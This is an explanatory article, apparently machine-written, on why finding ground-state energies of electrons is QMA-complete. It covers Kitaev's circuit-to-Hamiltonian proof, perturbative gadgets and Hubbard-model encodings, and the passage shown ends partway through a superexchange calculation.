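# Computational complexity of the quantum many-body and electronic structure problems

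## Electrons, energies and complexity classes

The quantum many-body problem is to work out how a large number of interacting quantum particles behave. In chemistry and materials science, electrons matter most, and scientists most often want to find the lowest energy that a set of electrons can have around fixed atomic nuclei. Chemists call this the electronic structure problem. They can compare such energies to predict the shape of a molecule or the speed of a reaction.

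Computer scientists have studied how hard the same task is to compute. *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (2021) proves that one standard form of it is as hard as anything in QMA, a class of problems that most specialists think even a quantum computer cannot solve efficiently in general. This result for the general problem leaves open how hard the calculation is for the particular molecules and materials that someone wants to design. A chemist looking for a better catalyst needs good energies for one family of compounds, not for every conceivable arrangement of nuclei. The question also comes up in arguments about how much a superintelligent AI system could design by calculation, with little laboratory work.

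### The electronic Hamiltonian

Nuclei are thousands of times heavier than electrons, so the electrons settle into a steady state before the nuclei have moved much. Chemists therefore hold the nuclei still and solve for the electrons alone, a step known as the Born–Oppenheimer approximation. The operator that gives the energy of a quantum system is its Hamiltonian. For electrons among fixed nuclei Chan (2024), in *Quantum chemistry, classical heuristics, and quantum advantage*, writes a Hamiltonian with four parts:

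H = T + V + W + E(nuc)

- T = −½ Σ ∇ᵢ² is the kinetic energy, summed over the electrons i. The operator ∇ᵢ² measures how sharply the wavefunction curves as electron i moves, so squeezing an electron into a small space costs energy.
- V = −Σ Zₐ / |rᵢ − Rₐ| is the attraction between each electron, at position rᵢ, and each nucleus, with charge Zₐ and position Rₐ.
- W = Σ 1 / |rᵢ − rⱼ| is the repulsion between electrons, with each pair counted once.
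- E(nuc) is the repulsion among the nuclei. It is a plain number once the nuclei are in place.

These formulas use atomic units, in which the unit of energy is the hartree, about 627.5 kcal/mol. The lowest eigenvalue of H is the ground-state energy, and the state with this energy is the ground state.

Molecules differ only in V, the constant E(nuc) and the number of electrons. T and W have the same form for every molecule, which is why density functional theory can define a universal functional. W also makes the problem hard, because without it each electron would move independently and a computer could solve for one electron at a time.

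Repeating the calculation for many positions of the nuclei gives an energy surface. Its minima are the stable structures and its saddle points are the transition states. The height of a saddle point above the starting minimum is the energy barrier to the reaction.

### Basis, determinant and correlation

Ignoring spin, the wavefunction of N electrons depends on 3N coordinates. Water has ten electrons, so a table with only ten grid points per coordinate would need 10³⁰ entries. Chemists avoid this by choosing a basis, a finite set of one-electron functions (orbitals) from which they build an approximate many-electron state. They usually choose bell-shaped Gaussian functions centred on the nuclei. But the exact wavefunction has a kink wherever two electrons meet, and smooth functions reproduce a kink badly. According to Chan, the resulting error shrinks only in proportion to 1/M, where M is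 the number of basis functions, so halving the error means doubling the basis.

The simplest many-electron state in a basis is a Slater determinant, which puts each electron in its own orbital. For two electrons in orbitals f and g, it is f(1)g(2) − g(1)f(2), up to a constant factor. Exchanging the electrons flips the sign, as quantum mechanics requires. If f and g are the same orbital with the same spin, the expression vanishes, which is the Pauli exclusion principle.

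The Hartree–Fock energy is the lowest energy a single determinant can have. Whitfield, Love and Aspuru-Guzik (2012), in *Computational Complexity in Electronic Structure*, say it is typically about 99% of the total energy. The remaining 1% can still be larger than the energy of a chemical bond. A carbon atom's total energy is about 37.8 hartree in magnitude, and 1% of that is more than twice the energy of a carbon–hydrogen bond, about 0.16 hartree.

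Chemists call the energy that a single determinant misses the correlation energy. A single determinant treats each electron as moving in the average field of the others, whereas real electrons avoid each other from moment to moment. Chan's rule of thumb is about 1 electronvolt (23 kcal/mol) of correlation energy for each pair of electrons that share an orbital.

### Chemical accuracy

The customary target for a calculated energy is an error of about 1 kcal/mol, or 1.6 millihartree, known as chemical accuracy. The target matters because reaction rates depend exponentially on energies. The Eyring equation, which Ruoff (2026), in *What Rate Theories Compute*, sets out in its general form, reads as follows for a reaction of a single molecule:

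k = κ (k_B T / h) exp(−ΔG‡ / RT)

Here k is the rate constant, T is the temperature, k_B and h are Boltzmann's and Planck's constants, and R is the gas constant. ΔG‡ is the free-energy barrier, and the electronic energy is usually its largest contribution. The factor κ corrects for effects such as molecules crossing the barrier and turning back.

At room temperature, with κ = 1, a molecule facing a barrier of 20 kcal/mol waits about 74 seconds on average before it reacts. If a calculation puts the barrier at 21 kcal/mol instead, the predicted wait is more than six and a half minutes. An error of 1.36 kcal/mol changes the rate tenfold, which is easily enough to make a chemist pick the wrong one of two catalysts. *Elucidating Reaction Mechanisms on Quantum Computers* (Reiher, Wiebe and colleagues, 2016) therefore set a stricter target of 0.1 millihartree for planned calculations on the enzyme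 nitrogenase. An error of that size shifts a room-temperature rate by about 11%.

An accurate electronic energy is not enough to determine a reaction rate. Ruoff stresses that even an exact energy barrier does not determine how molecules reach it or what happens after they cross. Motta and Rice (2021), in *Emerging quantum computing algorithms for quantum chemistry*, add the effects of solvent and of the many shapes a flexible molecule takes at room temperature.

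Chan points out that chemical accuracy also began as a standard for energy differences. Most programs compute two total energies and subtract them. In a large molecule, the error from regions far from the reacting bond is nearly the same before and after the reaction, so most of it cancels. A method can thus miss the total energy by far more than 1 kcal/mol and still give a useful barrier. This cancellation fails for methods that rely on random sampling, because their errors vary independently from one run to the next. The formal problems of complexity theory, however, specify the precision of the total energy.

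### Counting determinants

Full configuration interaction computes the exact energy within a basis by finding the lowest-energy linear combination of all the determinants that the basis allows. With m orbitals, p spin-up electrons and q spin-down electrons, there are C(m, p) × C(m, q) determinants, because the orbitals for each spin are chosen independently. Here C(m, p) is the number of ways to choose p things from m.

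For 18 electrons in 18 orbitals, with nine electrons spin-up, there are C(18,9)² = 48,620², or about 2.4 billion, determinants. In 2016, Reiher and colleagues gave that size as the practical limit of the traditional method. Vogiatzis, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *Pushing Configuration-Interaction to the Limit*, then treated 22 electrons in 22 orbitals and completed one iteration of the solution for 24 in 24, where about 914 billion determinants remained.

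Shayit, Liao and colleagues (2025) reported the largest calculation as of May 2025 in *Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction*. They used more than 10¹⁵ determinants for a single magnesium atom. The calculation took 8.6 hours on 1,500 nodes of a supercomputer, and they compressed the data from 112 petabytes to 457 terabytes.

| Electrons and orbitals | Formula | Determinants | Full calculation |
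|---|---|---|---|
| 18 in 18 | C(18,9)² | 2.4 × 10⁹ | Standard limit in 2016 |
| 22 in 22 | C(22,11)² | 5.0 × 10¹¹ | Vogiatzis and colleagues, 2017 |
| 12 in 100 (one spin state per orbital) | C(100,12) | 1.05 × 10¹⁵ | Shayit and colleagues, 2025 |
| 100 in 100 | C(100,50)² | 1.0 × 10⁵⁸ | None |

No foreseeable computer will store 10⁵⁸ numbers, so the 100-electron problem cannot be solved by listing every determinant. This does not rule out other methods, although popular accounts often conclude from it that the problem is out of reach. A deck of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orderings, yet a child can sort the deck in a few minutes because sorting does not involve looking through the orderings.

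Chemists have methods that avoid using the full list of determinants. *Go Green* (Loos, Damour and colleagues, 2024) treats a problem of 26 electrons in 23 orbitals, with 1.3 trillion determinants, which another group had just solved by brute force. It reaches an accuracy of about a millionth of a hartree with a fraction of the computation by selecting the determinants that matter, a tiny fraction of the total. *Precise Quantum Chemistry calculations with few Slater Determinants* (2025) introduces a method that uses a handful of determinants and optimises the orbitals of all of them. Its energies came within chemical accuracy of full configuration interaction, with computation that grows as the fourth power of the basis size. Reiher and colleagues report that another technique, the density matrix renormalization group, has reached about 100 orbitals, but they warn that it is not guaranteed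 to converge for strongly correlated molecules.

Each of these successes concerns particular molecules, so together they cannot rule out a molecule on which every shortcut fails. Claims about all possible methods need a different kind of argument, which computational complexity theory provides.

### Problems, classes and reductions

Complexity theory deals mostly with decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions asked of any input of a certain kind. "Is there a round trip through these towns of less than 2,000 km?" is a decision problem, and each list of towns is an instance of it. Finding a ground-state energy can be reduced to a decision problem, because a program that can answer "Is the ground-state energy below E?" for any E can close in on the energy by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

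Energies very close to E are hard to classify as above or below it, because any finite precision leaves some of them undecided. Whitfield and colleagues illustrate the remedy with a laboratory class in which students must decide whether a substance's heat capacity is above or below a critical value, and a reasonable instructor promises that no sample lies within one joule per kelvin of that value. The local Hamiltonian problem, the formal version of the ground-state question, includes a similar promise that the energy lies either below a or above b, where a < b.

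A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Comparing every pair of guests at a party to find a shared birthday takes polynomial time, since doubling the number of guests roughly quadruples the work. Trying every setting of a combination lock takes exponential time because each extra dial multiplies the work by ten. Computer scientists count polynomial methods as efficient. This convention is crude, since a polynomial method can be slower than an exponential one on inputs of practical size.

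P is the class of decision problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether two towns are within 300 km of each other by road, which navigation software does routinely.

NP is the class of decision problems whose yes-answers an ordinary computer can check in polynomial time, given the right evidence. The round-trip problem is in NP because anyone shown an itinerary can add up the distances, although finding a trip under 2,000 km may take a long search. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but nearly all specialists believe they do.

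BQP, the quantum counterpart of P, is the class of decision problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. The standard example is factoring large numbers, such as those that protect a bank's website. A large enough quantum computer could do this in polynomial time, and no known classical method can.

QMA stands to BQP as NP stands to P. The evidence is now a quantum state, which a quantum computer checks in polynomial time. If the answer is yes, some state passes the check with high probability. If the answer is no, every state fails with high probability. In the energy problem, the ground state serves as the evidence. It may be hard to find, but a quantum computer that is given the state can efficiently check whether its energy is below the required threshold. As far as anyone knows, a classical description could not always replace the state.

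A reduction is a way to solve one problem with a solver for another. For example, a calculator with a broken multiplication key can still multiply using its squaring key, because ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4. Multiplication therefore reduces to squaring, so squaring cannot be much easier than multiplication. To prove that the electron problem is hard, one has to translate problems already known to be hard into questions about electrons, not the other way around.

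A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is NP-hard, but it is not in NP because NP contains only yes-or-no problems. Deciding whether such a trip under 2,000 km exists is NP-complete.

An efficient method for one QMA-hard problem would thus yield an efficient method for every problem in QMA, which contains P, NP and BQP. No one has proved that QMA is larger than any of these classes, though researchers very widely believe it is. The theorem about electrons therefore implies that no quantum computer can solve every instance efficiently unless BQP equals QMA.

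### Worst case and typical case

These classifications concern the worst case. An algorithm must solve every instance, so a problem counts as hard even if the difficult instances are rare. For example, deciding whether a set of boxes fits into a given number of car boots is NP-complete, yet families load their cars each summer after a few attempts. If P and NP differ, every efficient packing method fails on some loads, but NP-completeness alone does not determine how many such loads there are or whether families encounter them.

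Whitfield and colleagues review Schuch and Verstraete's proof that finding the Hartree–Fock energy is NP-complete. Yet Hartree–Fock is the routine first step of most calculations on molecules. Chan explains why it is much easier in practice than the theorem implies. Distant parts of a molecule barely affect one another, so chemists can build a starting guess from solutions for the separate atoms, and from there the calculation often converges quickly.

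The program converges to a local minimum, however, and provides no proof that a lower one does not exist. *Quantum Chemistry in the Age of Quantum Computing* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion about the field's harder problems, that a general method with provable performance is unlikely, although heuristics have had some empirical success. Chemists have observed that the typical molecule is easy, but only among the molecules they have chosen to study.

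## The proof that finding a ground-state energy is QMA-complete

In 1999 Alexei Kitaev proved that finding the ground-state energy of a general quantum system, to a certain precision, is QMA-complete. Later hardness proofs for electrons build on his work. Kitaev showed how to turn any quantum computation into a collection of interacting particles whose lowest energy depends on the outcome of the computation. His particles are qubits, quantum systems with two basic states, |0⟩ and |1⟩. An electron's spin is an example, with |0⟩ for up and |1⟩ for down. A qubit can also be in a superposition α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, and measuring it then gives |0⟩ with probability |α|² and |1⟩ with probability |β|².

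### The local Hamiltonian problem

A Hamiltonian on n qubits is k-local if it is a sum of terms, H = H₁ + H₂ + … + H_r, each of which acts on at most k qubits. Locality keeps the description of a system short. For 100 qubits with an interaction between every pair, one writes down 4,950 small matrices of 16 numbers each, although the full matrix H has 2¹⁰⁰ rows. The k-local Hamiltonian problem is as follows:

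- The input is a k-local H, whose number of terms is at most polynomial in n, and two numbers a and b with b − a ≥ 1/poly(n). Each term has eigenvalues between 0 and 1.
- The promise is that the ground-state energy of H is either at most a or at least b.
- The question is which of the two holds.

The condition b − a ≥ 1/poly(n) lets the promise gap shrink as the system grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. A gap of 1/n³, which is one millionth for 100 qubits, satisfies the condition, but a gap of 1/2ⁿ shrinks too fast.

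Aharonov and Naveh, in *Quantum NP*, a survey of Kitaev's proof, point out that the problem contains 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem about satisfying many yes-or-no conditions at once. Suppose a host wants Anna to come, or Ben to come, or Carl to stay away. This condition fails only when Anna and Ben are absent and Carl is present. If |1⟩ means "present", the condition becomes a term that gives one unit of energy to |001⟩ and none to the other seven combinations. With one such term for each condition, the lowest energy is the smallest number of conditions that a guest list can break. The problem is therefore already NP-hard for k = 3. For k = 1 it is easy, because each qubit can take its own lowest-energy state independently of the others.

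### Checking a proposed ground state

Complexity theorists often describe QMA as an exchange between a prover, who has unlimited computing power but may lie, and a verifier, who has only a quantum computer. To show that the ground-state energy is at most a, the prover sends the ground state. The verifier picks one of the Hamiltonian's r terms at random and measures that term's energy in the state, using an extra qubit to turn an energy between 0 and 1 into a yes-or-no outcome. If the state has average energy E, the verifier accepts it with probability 1 − E/r.

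For a system with 100 terms, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the test accepts a ground state with probability at least 99.9% when the answer is yes, and accepts any state with probability at most 99.8% when the answer is no. A single test can barely distinguish these cases. With one test on each of 50,000 copies of the state, the expected number of rejections is at most 50 if the answer is yes and at least 100 if it is no.

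The verifier needs many copies because measuring a quantum state disturbs it and nobody can copy an unknown one. Aharonov and Naveh explain that entangling the copies does not help a dishonest prover. When the answer is no, every state fails the test often enough, including whatever state remains after the earlier copies have been measured.

The verifier needs more copies as the gap shrinks, and exponentially many if the gap is exponentially small, so the definition requires a gap of at least 1/poly(n). *The Complexity of Single-Interaction Hamiltonians* (Hecker, 2026) draws on a proof that an exponentially small gap raises the difficulty to PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and unlimited time.

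### Storing a computation in a ground state

To prove hardness, Kitaev had to translate every problem in QMA into a question about energy. Quantum circuit satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some input state makes a given verifier's quantum circuit accept (Bookatz 2013, *QMA-complete problems*). It is QMA-complete directly from the definition of the class, so Kitaev only needed to turn circuits into Hamiltonians.

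The circuit has N qubits and applies T gates U₁, U₂, …, U_T in order, each to one or two qubits. Some qubits hold the prover's evidence ξ, called the witness. The rest are workspace and start in |0⟩. The circuit accepts if measuring the first qubit at the end gives |1⟩.

The proof that 3-SAT is NP-complete uses a record of a computation that lists the memory contents at every moment. This record can be checked in small pieces, because each entry depends on only a few entries from the moment before. A quantum record written out moment by moment can't be checked this way. For example, the six-qubit states (|000000⟩ + |111111⟩)/√2 and (|000000⟩ − |111111⟩)/√2 are orthogonal, yet every measurement on five of the six qubits has the same outcome probabilities for both, so no test on five qubits at a time could detect that a gate had changed one state into the other.

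Kitaev followed an idea of Richard Feynman's and put all the moments into a single superposition, with a second register to serve as a clock. The result is known as the history state:

|η⟩ = (1/√(T+1)) Σₜ U_t … U₁|ξ, 0⟩ ⊗ |t⟩, with t running from 0 to T

The symbol ⊗ joins the state of the computing qubits to the state of the clock. This lets a local test compare successive moments of the computation. For instance, in the state (|0⟩|α⟩ + |1⟩|β⟩)/√2, the first qubit alone carries information about whether |α⟩ and |β⟩ agree. If they are equal, the first qubit is in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, and if they are orthogonal, measuring it in any basis gives either outcome with probability 1/2.

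The Hamiltonian is H = H_in + H_prop + H_out. In the formulas below, the operator |1⟩⟨1| gives energy 1 to |1⟩ and energy 0 to |0⟩, and |t⟩⟨t−1| moves the clock from t−1 to t.

- H_in = Σᵢ |1⟩⟨1|ᵢ ⊗ |0⟩⟨0|, summed over the workspace qubits. It raises the energy if a workspace qubit is in |1⟩ at time 0.
- H_prop = Σₜ ½(I ⊗ |t⟩⟨t| + I ⊗ |t−1⟩⟨t−1| − U_t ⊗ |t⟩⟨t−1| − U_t† ⊗ |t−1⟩⟨t|). Here I leaves a state unchanged and U_t† undoes the gate U_t. If a state has a part α at time t−1 and a part β at time t, this term contributes ½‖β − U_t α‖², half the squared distance between β and the correct output of the gate.
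- H_out = |0⟩⟨0|₁ ⊗ |T⟩⟨T|. It raises the energy if the first qubit is in |0⟩, the rejecting answer, at time T.

A history state has no energy from H_in or H_prop. If the circuit accepts the witness with probability 1 − ε, the energy from H_out is ε/(T+1), so a witness that is almost certain to pass gives a state with energy close to zero. No term in H fixes the witness qubits at the start, so minimising the energy amounts to searching over all possible witnesses. The harder half of the proof is to show that if the circuit rejects every witness, no state has low energy, including states that are not history states.

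### A circuit with one gate

The smallest case needs one workspace qubit q, one gate, a clock t that reads 0 or 1, and no witness. The system has four basis states |q, t⟩, so one can find its energies by hand.

Suppose that the gate is NOT, which swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩. The qubit starts in |0⟩ and ends in |1⟩, so the circuit accepts. H_prop links |0, 0⟩ to |1, 1⟩, and neither H_in nor H_out adds energy to these two states. For this pair H is the matrix

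[ ½  −½ ]
[ −½  ½ ]

with eigenvalues 0 and 1. The state with energy 0 is (|0, 0⟩ + |1, 1⟩)/√2, which is the history of the computation. The remaining states |1, 0⟩ and |0, 1⟩ combine a wrong start with a wrong answer, and they give energies 1 and 2.

Now replace NOT with a gate that does nothing. The qubit ends in |0⟩ and the circuit rejects. H_prop links |0, 0⟩ to |0, 1⟩, and H_out adds one unit of energy to |0, 1⟩:

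[ ½  −½ ]
[ −½  3/2 ]

The eigenvalues are 1 ± 1/√2, so the lowest is about 0.29. The other pair of states, which starts from the wrong input, has the same lowest energy.

The history state for the correct computation has energy ½ here, since half of its weight is on the rejecting answer. A state that stays at time 0 also has energy ½, since it violates the rule for the gate. The ground state combines the two, with about 85% of its weight at time 0 and 15% at time 1, and has energy of about 0.29. Determining whether the ground-state energy is 0 or about 0.29 therefore determines whether the circuit accepts.

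### Why longer circuits demand more precision

With more gates, a state can spread a violation of the rules thinly over many steps. H_prop determines how much energy this costs. After a change of basis that undoes the gates, H_prop has the same form for every circuit of T gates. It becomes a matrix of size T+1 with ½, 1, 1, …, 1, ½ on the diagonal and −½ beside it. Aharonov and Naveh recognise it as the matrix of a random walk along a line of T+1 points. Its eigenvalues are 1 − cos(πk/(T+1)) for k = 0, 1, …, T, so the smallest non-zero one is

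1 − cos(π/(T+1)) ≈ π²/(2(T+1)²)

This equals 1 for one gate, as in the NOT example, and about 0.04 for ten gates. The square appears because spreading a change of fixed total size over T steps leaves a mismatch of about 1/T at each step, and the energy depends on the square of the mismatch.

A further factor comes from the output term, which acts only at the last of the T+1 moments. *Space-Time Circuit-to-Hamiltonian Construction and Its Applications* (2013) gives the same fact as a probability, since measuring the clock of a history state with L gates yields the circuit's output with probability only 1/(L+1). Aharonov and Naveh combine a lower bound of 1/(2(T+1)²) for the propagation term with a factor of 1/(2(T+1)) for the input and output terms. They conclude that if the circuit almost certainly rejects every witness, the ground-state energy is at least 1/(4(T+1)³). They set b to this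 bound and a to the much smaller 1/T¹⁰.

For some circuits the ground-state energy can be calculated exactly, which shows how far it is from this bound. If every gate is classical, meaning that it turns each string of zeros and ones into another such string, and the circuit always rejects, the energy is 1 − cos(π/(2(T+1))). For one gate this gives the 0.29 found above.

| Gates T | Smallest non-zero eigenvalue of H_prop | Ground-state energy, classical circuit that always rejects | Proven lower bound b |
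|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

A circuit ten times as long requires about a hundred times the precision for these classical circuits, and a thousand times according to the general bound. The required precision grows polynomially in both cases, so the promise gap satisfies the definition and the reduction works.

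In *The Complexity of the Local Hamiltonian Problem*, Kempe, Kitaev and Regev use the same construction but multiply H_in, H_prop and H_out by suitable factors, so that the ground-state energy is below ε for an accepting circuit and above ¾ − ε for a rejecting one. These factors grow polynomially with the size of the circuit, so the promise gap still shrinks relative to the strongest interaction in the system.

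### From five qubits at a time to two

A clock that counts to T in binary needs about log₂(T+1) qubits, and each term of the Hamiltonian has to involve all of them. Kitaev kept the number of qubits per term constant by writing time t as t ones followed by zeros. With five clock qubits, 11000 means t = 2. The term that advances the clock from 2 to 3 involves only three neighbouring clock qubits, which change from 100 to 110. It also involves the two qubits of a gate, making five in total, which is why the original theorem is about 5-local Hamiltonians. An additional term raises the energy of invalid clock settings such as 01000.

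Physical forces rarely involve five particles at once. In *3-Local Hamiltonian is QMA-complete* (2003), Kempe and Regev reduced the number of particles per term to three by letting each gate term touch a single clock qubit. These simpler terms also produce invalid clock settings, so they multiplied the energy of those settings by a large factor. The proof uses what Kempe and colleagues call the projection lemma. Suppose H₂ gives zero energy to the wanted states and at least J to all others. For large J, adding H₂ to a Hamiltonian H₁ confines the ground state almost entirely to the wanted states. The error in the energy is at most ‖H₁‖²/(J − 2‖H₁‖), where ‖H₁‖ is the largest energy of H₁ in magnitude. If ‖H₁‖ = 10, choosing J = 820 limits the error to at most 1/8.

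Kempe and colleagues then proved that the problem remains QMA-complete even when each interaction involves at most two qubits. One of their two proofs introduced the perturbative gadget, a small group of extra qubits that makes simple interactions behave like a complicated one. The easiest gadget to follow is in Oliveira and Terhal's *The complexity of quantum spin systems on a two-dimensional square lattice*.

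Suppose a Hamiltonian contains the interaction A ⊗ B, where A acts on one group of qubits and B on another. Oliveira and Terhal remove this interaction and add a new qubit w, the mediator, which has energy 0 in state |0⟩ and a large energy Δ in state |1⟩. They then add the term √(Δ/2)(B − A) ⊗ X_w, where X_w flips the mediator. This term couples each group to w but does not couple the groups to each other.

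The mediator stays almost entirely in |0⟩, because |1⟩ costs so much energy. The coupling mixes in a little of |1⟩ nonetheless, and this lowers the energy by approximately

(B − A)²/2 = A²/2 + B²/2 − AB

Adding the terms A²/2 and B²/2, each involving one group, leaves an energy of AB, which is the interaction that Oliveira and Terhal removed.

Suppose A and B each take the value +1 or −1. If they are equal, the coupling vanishes and the gadget's total energy is exactly 1, the correct value. If they differ, the correct energy is −1, and the gadget gives −0.96 for Δ = 100 and −0.9996 for Δ = 10,000.

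Physicists call the same effect in magnetic materials superexchange, in which two spins influence each other through a particle between them. Oliveira and Terhal trace the calculation to Hendrik Kramers in 1934.

If A acts on three qubits and B on two, the gadget replaces a five-qubit interaction with interactions among at most four. Another round reduces the number to three, but this gadget can't reduce it further. Kempe and colleagues had already found a gadget that goes from three to two. They add three qubits and couple them so strongly that only |000⟩ and |111⟩ have low energy. Each original qubit, through an operator B₁, B₂ or B₃, can flip a different added qubit. Passing from |000⟩ to |111⟩ takes all three flips, which can happen in six orders, so the energy includes the term −6B₁B₂B₃.

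A gadget requires a large Δ. In Oliveira and Terhal's proof, Δ is the sixth power of the strength of the other interactions, divided by the square of the allowed error, so a strength of 10 and an error of 0.01 give a Δ of 10¹⁰. One can apply many gadgets in parallel, but only a fixed number of rounds in succession, because each round raises the energies to a higher power.

### Lattices and chains

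In Kitaev's construction, qubits can interact at any distance. Oliveira and Terhal proved that the problem remains QMA-complete for qubits on a two-dimensional square grid that interact only with their nearest neighbours. They first rearrange the circuit so that, after each gate, swaps move the state of all N qubits to a fresh row. Each qubit then takes part in at most three operations, and the clock qubits lie along the path of the computation. Gadgets then reduce the interactions to pairs, remove crossings between them and fit the result onto the grid.

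The layout is large. A circuit with 100 qubits and 1,000 gates takes up 100,000 computing qubits and 199,900 clock qubits, before any gadgets.

The result for chains was more surprising, because finding the lowest energy of a line of classical particles is easy. A program can start at one end and record the lowest energy so far for each state of the latest particle. Aharonov, Gottesman, Irani and Kempe proved that the quantum problem is QMA-complete on a line if each particle has 12 states, and *The Local Hamiltonian problem on a line with eight states is QMA-complete* (2013) reduced the number to eight. The extra states serve as the clock by marking how far the computation has gone. Oliveira and Terhal thought it unlikely that the problem is QMA-complete for a line of qubits. The spectral gap of the hard chains shrinks as they grow longer, and the problem is easier for chains whose gap does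 not shrink.

The interactions in these systems differ from place to place, whereas a crystal repeats the same pattern throughout. Gottesman and Irani proved hardness even for a chain in which every neighbouring pair has the same interaction. As Hecker explains, only the size of such a system can vary, so the length of the chain encodes the problem instance. A chain of about a million particles corresponds to an input of only 20 binary digits. Gottesman and Irani therefore measure difficulty against the number of digits, and their class, QMA_EXP, gives the verifier time exponential in that number.

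### Which interactions are hard

Cubitt and Montanaro asked which kinds of interaction are enough for hardness. They fixed a set of interactions between pairs of qubits and allowed any pattern of pairs, with any strength for each pair. They found only four outcomes:

- If the interactions are really sums of one-qubit terms, the problem is in P.
- If a single change of axes turns them all into classical interactions, like those in the guest-list example, the problem is NP-complete.
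- If they are equivalent to the Ising model in a transverse field, a simple model of a magnet, the problem is as hard as that model. This model is stoquastic, which means roughly that its ground state has no minus signs.
- In every other case the problem is QMA-complete.

Stoquastic problems have their own complexity class, StoqMA. According to *Frustration Free Stoquastic Local Hamiltonian with Sub-Constant Gap is in NP* (2026), StoqMA lies inside QMA, and its verifier is classical except for one final quantum measurement.

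Finding the ground-state energy of the Heisenberg model, a standard description of magnetic materials, is QMA-complete. The interaction between two spins is X⊗X + Y⊗Y + Z⊗Z, where X, Y and Z are the Pauli operators for a spin along three perpendicular axes. Two spins that point in opposite directions along every axis form a singlet, which has energy −3. The three states orthogonal to the singlet have energy +1. In an antiferromagnet every interaction has positive strength, so each pair would have its lowest energy as a singlet. But a spin that forms a singlet with one neighbour cannot also form one with another, so the lowest energy of a triangle of spins is −3, compared with −9 for three separate pairs.

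If every strength is negative, the material is a ferromagnet, and its ground state is easy to find because all the spins can point the same way. Hecker credits Piddock and Montanaro with proving that finding the ground-state energy of the antiferromagnetic model, where the strengths can take any positive values, is QMA-complete.

Hecker then requires every term to be the same interaction at the same strength, so only the network of connections varies. He proves that the problem is still QMA-complete for a particular three-qubit interaction. He replaces an interaction of strength five, for example, with five copies of strength one, each with its own extra qubit. For systems in which every qubit has a limited number of neighbours within a limited distance, he needs an eight-qubit interaction. His results do not settle the case of two-qubit interactions with equal strengths.

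### What the theorem covers

Kitaev's theorem states that every verifying circuit can be converted into a Hamiltonian whose ground-state energy shows whether the circuit accepts some witness. The conversion goes only from circuits to Hamiltonians, so it gives no reason to think that a Hamiltonian not built this way contains a difficult computation.

Even Hamiltonians built by Kitaev's recipe are often easy. The one-gate example takes a few lines of algebra. A circuit that tests whether a number is even also becomes an elaborate system with a clock, but the number's last digit is enough to predict the system's energy. If a circuit takes no witness, a quantum computer can run it. The hard instances are those in which the circuit checks for a witness that no efficient method can find. Like any worst-case result, the theorem does not give the proportion of such instances among all local Hamiltonians.

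The precision in the theorem also matters. *Derandomised tensor product gap amplification for quantum Hamiltonians* (2025) scales the Hamiltonian so that all its energies lie between 0 and 1. It then describes the conjecture, known as the quantum PCP conjecture, that the problem is still hard when the promise gap does not shrink as the system grows. If it is true, even estimating the ground-state energy to within a fixed percentage of the energy range is hard in the worst case.

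The proven results are closer to this than they may appear. *Rounding Almost Commuting Hamiltonians* (2026) records that the 2-local problem is QMA-complete when the gap per term shrinks only as m^(−c), where m is the number of terms and c is any positive number, such as 0.03. Placing many separate copies of a hard system side by side can achieve this slow rate. The gap per term stays the same while m grows, so the gap looks larger relative to the size of the whole, but each copy is as hard as before.

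In each of these constructions, the person writing the proof can choose the interactions, their strengths, the network or the length of a chain. A chemist has much less choice and can vary only the nuclei and the number of electrons.

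## Hardness proofs for electrons and molecules

Electrons have the same kinetic energy operator and repel one another by the same law in every molecule, so a hardness proof for electrons must encode the computation in something else. Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete encoded it in a magnetic field that varies from site to site, and Bryan O'Gorman, Sandy Irani, Bill Fefferman and James Whitfield encoded it in the shapes of the orbitals. Both proofs make electrons behave like interacting spins, whose ground-state energy was already known to be hard to find. In October 2026 OpenAI released many manuscripts written by one of its AI models, one of which claims that ordinary nuclei are enough to encode the computation.

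### Spins made of electrons

An electron's spin can serve as a qubit, but electrons are identical and can trade places, so a qubit can't be tied to a particular electron. The proofs instead define each qubit as the spin of whichever electron is at a particular site. This definition works only if every site holds exactly one electron.

Most arrangements of electrons break the rule of one electron per site. Each site has room for one electron of each spin, so ten electrons on ten sites can be arranged in C(20,10) = 184,756 ways. Only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of these have one electron on every site. The proofs assign a high energy to all the others.

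In the Hubbard model, electrons sit on a lattice of sites and can hop to a neighbouring site with amplitude t, which sets how strongly hopping lowers the energy. Two electrons on the same site, which must have opposite spins, raise the energy by U. If there are as many electrons as sites and U is much larger than t, the low-energy states have one electron on each site and differ only in their spins. Physicists use the model to study magnetism and high-temperature superconductivity.

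A proof of QMA-completeness also needs a translation in the other direction, from electrons to qubits, so that a quantum computer can check a proposed ground state. The Jordan–Wigner transform does this by assigning a qubit to each combination of site and spin. The qubit is |1⟩ if an electron is there and |0⟩ if not. Products of Z operators on the qubits in between account for the minus sign that appears when two electrons change places.

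### Superexchange between two sites

Electrons in the Hubbard model have no magnetic force between them, yet their spins interact. Two sites with two electrons of opposite spin are enough to show why. There are four arrangements:

- |↑,↓⟩ and |↓,↑⟩, with one electron on each site and energy 0
- |↑↓,0⟩ and |0,↑↓⟩, with both electrons on one site and energy U

Hopping connects each of the first two to each of the last two. It is easiest to work with the singlet s = (|↑,↓⟩ − |↓,↑⟩)/√2 and the state d = (|↑↓,0⟩ + |0,↑↓⟩)/√2. Four hops lead from s to d, and each contributes t/2, so the total amplitude is 2t. For these two states the Hamiltonian is the matrix

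[ 0  −2t ]
[ −2t  U ]

and its lowest eigenvalue is

E = (U − √(U² + 16t²)) / 2

When U is much larger than t, the square root is approximately U + 8t²/U, so E ≈ −4t²/U.

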